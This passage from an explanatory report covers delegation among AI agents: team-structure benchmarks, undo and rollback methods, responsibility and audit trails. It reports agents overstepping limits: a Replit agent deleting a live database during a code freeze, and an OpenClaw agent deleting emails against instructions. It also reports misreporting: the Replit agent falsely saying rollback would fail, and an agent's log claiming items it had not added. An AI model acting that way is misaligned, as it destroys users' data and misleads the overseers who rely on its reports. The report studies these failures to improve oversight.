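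Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from the same developer on a web research benchmark. For all three developers they tried, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be right, because the orchestrator may cause most failures even if a stronger model wouldn't fix them. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 reason longer as an orchestrator lowered the share of steps it got right from 30% to 25%. They think its long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports it should attend to.

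There is also more direct evidence that reviewing sub-agents' work helps. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into agents' responses and found that performance fell by 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an agent to review it recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents.

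Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a similar benefit in their own company's product, which has more than 50 agents. Some of these agents act as critics that can reject a plan, a piece of code or a finished result. The researchers say the system intercepts over 90% of errors before a user sees them, with an overhead of 38.6%.

### When a team of agents beats one

Kim and colleagues tested how much the structure of a team matters. The revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

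- **Independent:** several agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with each other until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but sub-agents can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools and prompts. They also matched the total amount of text the models could generate while reasoning, so agents in a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what a team could do if its owner paid for more.

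The table gives average success rates. Some of the figures for independent teams are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
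| Planning in a Minecraft-style game (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Teams of agents helped most with financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often didn't look widely enough.

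In the planning game, each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

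Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks (66.4%) and web research (34.7%). But across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so neither teams nor single agents had a general advantage.

Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with a turning point at a success rate of about 45%. But a low single-agent success rate isn't enough to justify a team. A centralised team raised success by 81% on financial analysis and lowered it by 19% on command-line tasks, although single agents did almost equally badly at both. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each.

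### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as many tasks as single agents, because single agents already failed about half of them, though the paper's description of mistakes cascading to the final output could suggest that reading.

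The factors measure extra work in the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. Kim and colleagues analysed the text in these traces to estimate how much additional computation came from failures of coordination. They define a separate ratio for failed tasks and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates they report for each design gives similar or slightly lower numbers:

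| Design | Average turns per task | Extra work in the traces | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. Agents in an independent team never communicate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them when classifying errors. The study also uses the same factor for a design on every benchmark. This factor didn't significantly predict success on its own once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

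The ratio for failed tasks varies much more between benchmarks than between designs. For centralised teams, it was 0.57 in financial analysis and 1.66 in the planning game. An auditor who wants to know whether delegation increases errors should therefore calculate this ratio on the organisation's own tasks instead of relying on an average.

The types of error agents made are better evidence that checking by an orchestrator helps. Single agents overlooked information they needed, such as a fact established earlier, at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves less. They still solved no more tasks on average than single agents, which suggests that the overhead of coordinating cancelled out the benefit of checking when the budget was fixed.

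### Letting the main agent decide when to delegate

Kim and colleagues fixed the structure of each team in advance. In most commercial products, the main agent decides whether to call a sub-agent. Ding and colleagues tested how well eight models make this decision. Their benchmark has 166 office tasks, such as managing a course or writing a report from sales data. Annotators judged that 89 would benefit from sub-agents and that the main agent could do the other 77 efficiently alone.

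Each model did every task once as a single agent and once with the option of calling specialised sub-agents. The table compares the two.

| Model | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Delegated when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | +10.2 | 26 | 9 | 16.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | +10.2 | 20 | 3 | 59.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.2 | 16 | 9 | 64.9% |
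| MiniMax-M3 | +3.6 | 26 | 20 | 9.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.2 | 7 | 5 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 11 | 11 | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | 15 | 22 | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −21.7 | 9 | 45 | 93.5% |

In total, 130 failures became successes and 124 successes became failures. Ding and colleagues attribute more than half of the new failures to errors passed from one agent to the next. These errors account for 33 of the 45 new failures behind GPT-5.6-Sol's poor result. The model called sub-agents for almost everything, and later agents often used the results without checking them.

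Some of the changes do not come from delegation. MiniMax-M3 seldom called a sub-agent. It worked alone on 24 of the 26 tasks it newly solved and 14 of the 20 it newly failed, a net gain of 10 tasks, or 6 percentage points, without delegation. The main agent's prompt was different when sub-agents were available, and results also vary by chance from run to run. The changes of about 4 points for GLM-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 are therefore too small to attribute to delegation with any confidence. GPT-5.6-Sol's loss of 36 tasks is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

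Better decisions about when to delegate may save time without making the work more accurate. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' ideal plan for each task, including which sub-agents to call and when. On the tasks it delegated, its success rate was about the same as a single agent's. The delegated tasks it solved took about 13% fewer sequential steps, because sub-agents worked in parallel, but cost about 3.2 times as much. The extra cost could be worthwhile when someone is waiting for an answer, but not for a job that runs overnight.

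### Which conditions for delegation have evidence

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation should transfer authority and responsibility along with the work. Their framework requires an orchestrator to keep assessing what its sub-agents can do, change its plan when something goes wrong, and leave a record that others can audit. It also requires the wider system to be able to match large numbers of tasks to agents and to prevent one failure from bringing down the rest.

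They also give more specific advice on assigning and verifying work. It is a proposal, without experiments of its own, but the results from Kim and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues bear on some of it:

| Condition | Evidence from the two studies |
|---|---|
| Don't delegate tasks that are too small to justify the overhead | Supported by the planning game and by the cost of unnecessary delegation in office tasks |
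| Match each sub-task to a suitable sub-agent | Mixed; specialised sub-agents changed how often one model delegated more than how often it succeeded |
| Check each result before using it | Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of six benchmarks, though checking wasn't the only difference |
| Keep splitting until someone can check every part | Neither study tests this |
| Pass on only the permissions a sub-task needs | Ding and colleagues restricted sub-agents' tools but had no unrestricted group for comparison |
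| Agree on progress reports and monitoring before work starts | Neither study tests this |
| Stop or call a person when a sub-task that can't be undone fails | Neither study tests this |

On the second condition, Ding and colleagues compared general-purpose sub-agents with specialised ones, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent. With specialised sub-agents, the main agent delegated in 83% of the tasks that called for it, up from 47%, but also in 57% of the tasks that didn't, up from 9%. Giving an agent a list of specialists seems to make it delegate more, so the list should probably come with guidance on when not to delegate.

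Long chains of delegation make checking harder. If agent A gives work to B and B gives part of it to C, A may be unable to inspect C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C and send A a signed report. The signature proves that the report came from B, but A still has to rely on B to check well, so they also want a trusted third party to certify B's methods. This monitoring costs more for more important tasks, and they accept that using a person may sometimes be cheaper.

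### Comparing the sub-agent with the person it replaces

Kim and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all compare agents with other agents. None of them had a person do the sub-task, so their results can't show whether errors rise when an agent replaces a person. A team of agents that outperforms a single agent could still do the sub-task worse than the person it replaced.

An organisation can run this comparison itself before it removes the person, but counting only final errors would take a long time. In the delivery example, the person's total error rate is 4.0% and the sub-agent's is 5.5%. By a standard calculation, each would have to handle about 2,900 orders to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

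It is much quicker to plant errors, as in the test for checkpoints, and count how many the person and the sub-agent each catch. If the person catches half and the sub-agent a tenth, about 25 planted errors each would usually be enough to show the difference. The errors should be the kind the upstream agent really makes, and they should be scattered among many ordinary orders so that the person is no more alert than on a normal day.

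The errors that only the person notices show the designer which checks to add. If most of them are orders of an unusual size, a simple rule may replace that part of the person's work. If they have nothing obvious in common, the person is probably using knowledge that nobody has written down, and the organisation should keep a checkpoint there until it identifies that knowledge.

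## Making actions reversible

Some errors get past every check, and the harm they cause depends on whether anyone can undo them. Approving an action doesn't make it easier to undo, so to make it reversible, a designer usually has to change the action or the tools that carry it out.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these conditions to some common actions.

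| Action | What undoing it takes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Deleting the draft | Nothing, if nobody has read it |
| Editing a file | A copy of the old version | Whatever people did with the wrong version |
| Emailing a customer | Nothing can undo it, though a second email can correct it | The customer has read the first one |
| Paying an invoice | The recipient or the bank has to return the money | Fees and delay |
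| Deleting a record | A trash folder or a backup | Changes made since the last backup are lost |
| Disclosing a password | Nothing can undo it, though a new password limits the harm | Whatever an outsider did before the change |

The same action can be easy to undo in one program and impossible to undo in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab without saving, and then restored the tab. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text from an editor that supports formatting.

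This makes it hard to label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help rate 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to undo than they were first labeled. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that outsiders had seen a change. A designer should therefore write down why an action counts as reversible, so others can check the assumption.

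### What an undo is worth

An undo only helps if someone notices the mistake in time to use it. Let d be the chance of that, r the cost of undoing the action and H the full harm if nobody does. The expected loss from a wrong action is then:

L = d·r + (1 − d)·H

If H = 10,000, r = 100 and d = 0.8, L is 80 + 2,000 = 2,080, compared with 10,000 without an undo. The cost model for checkpoints uses the same L, so a good undo makes a review less valuable. If 2% of actions are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, each review saves 160 on average without the undo and about 33 with it. The saving is even smaller if the reviewer mostly catches errors that someone would have noticed later anyway.

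Unnoticed errors cause almost all of the remaining loss. Making the undo free would lower L only from 2,080 to 2,000, while raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower it to 1,090. A d of 0.8 may be optimistic. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects, and at that rate L would be 6,139.

The formula also shows why drafts that commit automatically add little protection if people rarely review them. Suppose an agent saves each payment as a draft that goes through after 24 hours unless someone objects. If nobody opens the drafts, d is zero and L is still 10,000. If someone opens one draft in 20 and always spots the error, L is 9,505. A draft that expires unless someone commits it is safer, although a correct payment will be late if people forget to commit it.

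The formula assumes that the undo always works. If it fails 10% of the time and each failure causes the full harm, L rises from 2,080 to 2,880, which is a reason to test backups before anyone needs them.

### Staging a change before it counts

Write staging splits a change into two steps. In Safin and Balta's version, the propose step creates a provisional record and the commit step makes it official. If the proposal is wrong, someone can discard it without changing the official record. If the software doesn't support drafts, a separate layer can hold the change until a person commits it, though this adds some delay. Staging can't restore anything after the commit or undo the disclosure of a draft that people have already read.

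*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to a whole task. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy of its workspace, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software then checks everything together before committing or discarding all of it. This can catch actions that are harmful only in combination, such as reading logs that contain a secret key and then sending the team a summary of them.

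Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. The harmful effect went through in all 45 when the agent ran normally, and in none with Cordon. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon targets, so the perfect score may not carry over to other risks. When every request was approved automatically, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

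### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback restores it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery. Some 2026 experiments do measure recovery.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent return to an earlier point in its own work. The software saves the agent's files and its record of the conversation at each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a saved point and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the record to that point and adds the note.

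Letting GPT-5.4 go back to an earlier point in its work raised its success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a second test, the agent continued each of 50 failed runs with and without this ability. It succeeded in 30% of them with it and 8% without it.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the software reset the agent's record but not its files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, probably because the agent no longer had a record of its changes to the files. Restoring the files but not the record gave a success rate of 65.9%.

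These results depend on good feedback. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement it had failed, so the agent rarely had to find the mistake itself. In an office, where nobody supplies such feedback, d would probably be lower. The rollback also covers only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a change in another company's system.

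Even within a workspace, a rollback may miss some changes. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with Git, a version-control tool, on five kinds of failed run with three trials each. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences from the original files, mainly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the agent couldn't resume its work in any of the 15 trials. The agent could resume in 12 trials when a clean-up command was added, and in all 15 with Cordon.

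A rollback can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added an edit by someone else and then restored the original. This erased the second edit in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version, and removed only the agent's change. It worked in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. Organisations that test their rollback should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

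### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the old state, a second action may offset the first, as a refund offsets a charge. Database engineers have used this approach, called a "saga", since the 1980s. They pair each step with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems designed to reverse their agents' actions. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what the other agents have done. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a reviewer can inspect those steps before approving the action.

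In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use a holiday booking to show the limits of compensation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the confirmation email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

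Before compensating for an action, an agent also has to know whether the action happened. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it issues a refund without checking, it may refund a charge that never happened.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53.3% of their trials. Follow-up tests with commercial models also found a gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

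The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With keys, correct recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But only three of the twelve services in the test supported keys, so duplicates across all twelve fell only to 45.4%. An agent's designer can't add this protection alone, because the receiving service has to support it.

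### Holding an action back

Delayed execution holds an action for a while so that someone can cancel it before it takes effect. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action does $10,000 of harm, and cancelling one costs $100. If a delay raises the chance of noticing an error in time from zero to 30%, it saves about $59 per action on average, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than that. A delay doesn't make an action reversible after its release, and an offer may expire during the wait.

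Waiting for a particular event can work better than waiting for a fixed time. In the holiday example, Atomix holds the confirmation email until all the bookings have succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods, running 500 trials of each. In every trial the task failed or was cancelled, so the email should never have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
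| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Holding the email until the task succeeds | 0 |
| The same, but with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much the protection depends on someone correctly marking the email as irreversible.

Holding actions back didn't clearly improve recovery from ordinary faults. In a customer-service test where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while restoring a saved state and trying again completed 53%. Each method was tested on only 30 tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

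A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Waghmare and Sufi tested two previews of file edits and confirmed that neither changed the file. Cordon allows a more realistic dry run by running the command on a shadow copy. In one test, a routine clean-up command deleted more files in the copy than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions. A dry run can't restore anything, and it can miss effects outside the copy. Its result can also be out of date if someone changes the files before the real run. There is much less experimental evidence for dry runs than for rollback.

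### Recovering when there is no exact undo

Suppose an agent posts a spreadsheet of employees' personal details in a company-wide chat channel instead of a private one. It can delete the message, but some people may already have seen it. It could also check who still has access, tell the people affected and repost the file in the private channel. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies how an agent should choose among such remedies.

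Twenty people with programming skills first compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. Their answers yielded eight criteria, including speed, likelihood of success, side effects, communication and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans using these criteria. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough, long-term ones. But the context mattered, and communication counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

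People often disagreed about which plan was better. For 130 pairs of plans that two people judged separately, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues think this reflects real differences in what people value. If so, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a plan that its user wouldn't.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security problems, and the agent has either 15 or 50 steps to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task in three ways. In one, it acted directly. In the other two, the system generated ten plans and another model chose one for Claude to carry out. The model choosing the plan was either GPT-4.1, which compared the plans using the eight criteria, or a small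 model trained on the 1,130 human judgments.

Human judges compared the complete attempts. On a scale like the one for chess ratings, choosing with the trained model scored 120 points above simply acting, and choosing with GPT-4.1 scored 75 points above. At those scores, people would prefer attempts made with the trained model over simply acting about 67% of the time, and those made with GPT-4.1 about 61% of the time. The advantage was greatest when the agent had only 15 steps.

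These ratings show which recovery people preferred, not how much harm the agent undid. Li and colleagues also assumed that the harm had already been detected, which amounts to setting d to 1 in the formula. Better recovery plans reduce r and some of the lasting damage, but they don't help with mistakes that nobody notices.

### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

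The freeze was only an instruction, and no software kept the agent away from the live data. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good, so people should check whether an undo works instead of asking the agent that made the mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation limits what an agent can reach even if it ignores an instruction.

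The email deletion that Yan cites as a warning about unenforced instructions happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was larger. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent ran out of room for its record of the session and compressed it, losing her instruction. The requirement to pause was recorded nowhere else. TechBriefly puts the number of deleted emails at more than 200, while Goldman describes the whole inbox as deleted.

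Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to its computer to shut it down. A person who notices a mistake in time also needs a stop control within reach.

Yue's post doesn't mention how many emails she recovered. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, include a command to "trash EVERYTHING" older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she could probably have restored any that the agent had only moved there. A safer design would have let the agent only label emails for deletion, leaving Yue to delete them herself. That limit would have applied even after the agent lost her instruction.

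## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

When an agent does something wrong, "who was responsible?" can mean who caused the error, who could have prevented it, or who is accountable for it. The answers often differ, and they depend on whether the system uses a checkpoint, an escalation rule or a sub-agent.

Suppose a city council uses an agent to review housing benefit. The agent misreads a tenant's monthly income of €1,240 as €12,400 and stops her payments.

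| Design | What caused the error | Who could have prevented it | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: a case officer approves every stopped payment | The agent's misreading | The officer, if her screen showed the payslip; otherwise whoever designed the screen | The council, and the officer for her review |
| Escalation: the agent asks below 90% confidence, and this case scored 97% | The agent's misreading | Whoever set the threshold, if past misreadings had often scored above 90% | The council, and the threshold-setter for choosing 90% |
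| Delegation: another company's sub-agent reads the payslip, and the council's orchestrator acts on the figure | The sub-agent's misreading | The council, which operates the orchestrator and could have made it compare the figure with last month's | The council, and the sub-agent's developer for the faulty reading |

In every row, the developer of the payslip-reading software could have prevented the error with better testing. The rows differ in who had the last realistic chance to catch it. Under the checkpoint, that was a person reviewing this tenant's case, while under escalation it was whoever had set the escalation threshold months earlier and never saw her case.

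In every row, the council answers for the error because it decided to use the agent on people's benefits. Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for a harm from being to blame for it. Someone who must answer owes the people affected an explanation, which can be a justification or an excuse. Blame is appropriate only if neither holds up. Their account doesn't settle who has to pay compensation.

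Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer even for harm that nobody could have foreseen, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harm of that kind. This is their reply to the objection that people can't respond to a danger they can't see. The council, for example, could have planned for misread numbers even though it couldn't have predicted the problem with this payslip.

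On their view, the council and the developer can each be fully responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. The council therefore can't turn the tenant away by blaming a supplier's mistake. However, their account deals with one person in charge of an agent, and they say institutions and chains of agents need further work.

### The moral crumple zone

The case officer is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person nearest to a failure protects the technology and its owner.

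One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Many people blamed the operators, who had misjudged how much cooling water was in the reactor. But a valve had stuck open, and a light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Tomašev and colleagues warn that organisations could similarly add human experts to chains of agents merely to absorb liability.

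To see if the case officer is in this position, an auditor can check whether she has the information, time, authority and skill to do the job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) give a similar list, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They say an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene before a small problem becomes serious.

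An officer who reviews an agent's proposals lacks information if her screen shows "income above limit" without the payslip. She lacks time if she has to review 400 cases in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each, including opening the payslip. She lacks authority if only her manager can reject a proposal, and skill if nobody has told her that the software sometimes misplaces decimal points.

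Blaming her would be unfair if she missed the error because she lacked any of these. If she had all four and approved the case without opening the payslip, some blame is reasonable. A low catch rate doesn't show which of the two happened. But when most reviewers miss the same error, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the design is more likely to be at fault than any one reviewer.

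The person who sets the threshold often passes this test more easily than the approver. Someone who spends three weeks choosing a threshold can study thousands of past cases and change the number if it works badly. Replacing a checkpoint with escalation may therefore move responsibility to someone better able to carry it, provided the record shows who chose the threshold.

Putting a person's name on each decision may still help, because people may take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). In simulated flight tasks, people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they were accountable for their performance or accuracy. The experiments on approving agents' actions didn't test the effect of accountability, and it can't help an officer who never sees the payslip.

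A named person also gives the tenant someone to appeal to. Baum and colleagues argue that the people a decision affects have a right to demand reasons, even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. The tenant also needs someone who can reopen her case and restore the payment, and that may not be the officer who approved the decision. The council could name a manager for appeals without making the officer responsible for things the officer couldn't control.

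Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval deliberately harder in uncertain cases, for instance by asking the reviewer to write a justification, and keeping it easy in routine cases to limit approval fatigue. The justification could still become a formality, with the reviewer pasting in the same sentence each time.

### What the audit trail must hold

An audit trail records who or what decided each step, on what information and under whose authority. When work passes between agents, the trail also has to show what each one received and what information was lost between them. A useful record of the tenant's case would include the following.

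| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who assigned the task, and with what authority | The council allows the orchestrator to stop payments but not to close claims |
| Which agent did each step, including its version | The income reader, version 4.2 |
| What the agent received and returned | An image of the payslip went in, and "€12,400" came out |
| What the next agent received | The figure, without the image |
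| Which automatic checks ran | A check that the figure was a number, but no comparison with last month |
| The confidence score, the threshold and who set it | 97%, 90% and the head of the benefits office |
| What any reviewer saw and decided | The officer saw the figure but not the payslip, and approved after 41 seconds |
| What actually changed | The benefits database shows that the payment stopped |

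The fourth row shows why the orchestrator couldn't have noticed the misreading by looking at the payslip. The seventh row protects the officer by showing what information she was given, because she would look careless if the record held only the word "approved".

The last row should come from the database instead of the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a session in which an agent's log listed three items it had added to a restaurant order, but the cart contained only two. The log showed what the agent had tried to do, and the user took it as proof of the result, as operators did with the light at Three Mile Island.

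An agent's explanation of its own decision is useful evidence, but it may not match how the model reached that decision. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and because the log contains payslips, the council has to restrict who can read it.

The supplier of the income reader may keep its own log under its own reference number. If nobody can match that number to the council's case, both companies can have complete records and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. Every agent should therefore pass on the same case number.

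The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that when agents delegate to sub-agents or work across organisations, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the part of the system where the orchestrator runs, should keep human oversight and the audit trail coherent along the whole chain. This is guidance and not law, but it answers the practical question of who should be responsible, since no sub-agent's supplier can see the whole chain.

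In the benefit case, the council is the operator. It would have to write access to the supplier's logs into the contract, since asking for them after a complaint may be too late. It would also have to make sure that somebody can stop the sub-agents as well as the orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar rule for liability. An agent that delegates part of its work remains liable for the whole result and must make any claim against its sub-agent separately. For long chains they suggest "liability firebreaks", which nobody has tested in practice. At these points, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software can't pay compensation, so an agent's acceptance of liability only matters if a company has agreed to cover it.

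### Whether people can find the error

A complete record helps only if someone can find the error in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for its user and lists its steps with screenshots.

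In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

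For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the standard display and linked each item to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with the expanded one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The paper doesn't give the counts in the second and third rows of the table, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

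| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. They seemed to catch wrong answers faster with the new display, but were also more confident when they were wrong. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

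The green ticks on the new display may have added to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it hadn't. An audit display that works this way would repeat the agent's mistake and make it look verified. A tick should depend on a separate check, such as comparing the income figure with the payslip.

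Conditions in the study were fairly favourable, because participants knew they were there to judge the answers and could redo each task in a browser, although they had only about five minutes per task. Someone investigating the tenant's complaint would have more time and would already know that the result was wrong. The 54% is therefore a better guide to routine reviews of finished work than to investigations.

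### Automatic searches for the faulty step

An investigator can use software to search a failed run for the step that went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. The first widely used test of this was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. According to *FALAT* (2026), the runs came from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

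The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and a later step reported five films instead of six. The decisive step is the comparison, even though the error becomes visible in the final answer.

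*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls early accuracy at finding the step that caused a failure "miserable", even for the best models of the time. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *DeFA*. Their method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. A model then judges which correction would have saved the run.

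The table compares DeFA with two of the original 2025 methods, all using GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. Deng and colleagues used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark. They scored identification of the responsible agent only on the 89 runs from multi-agent systems.

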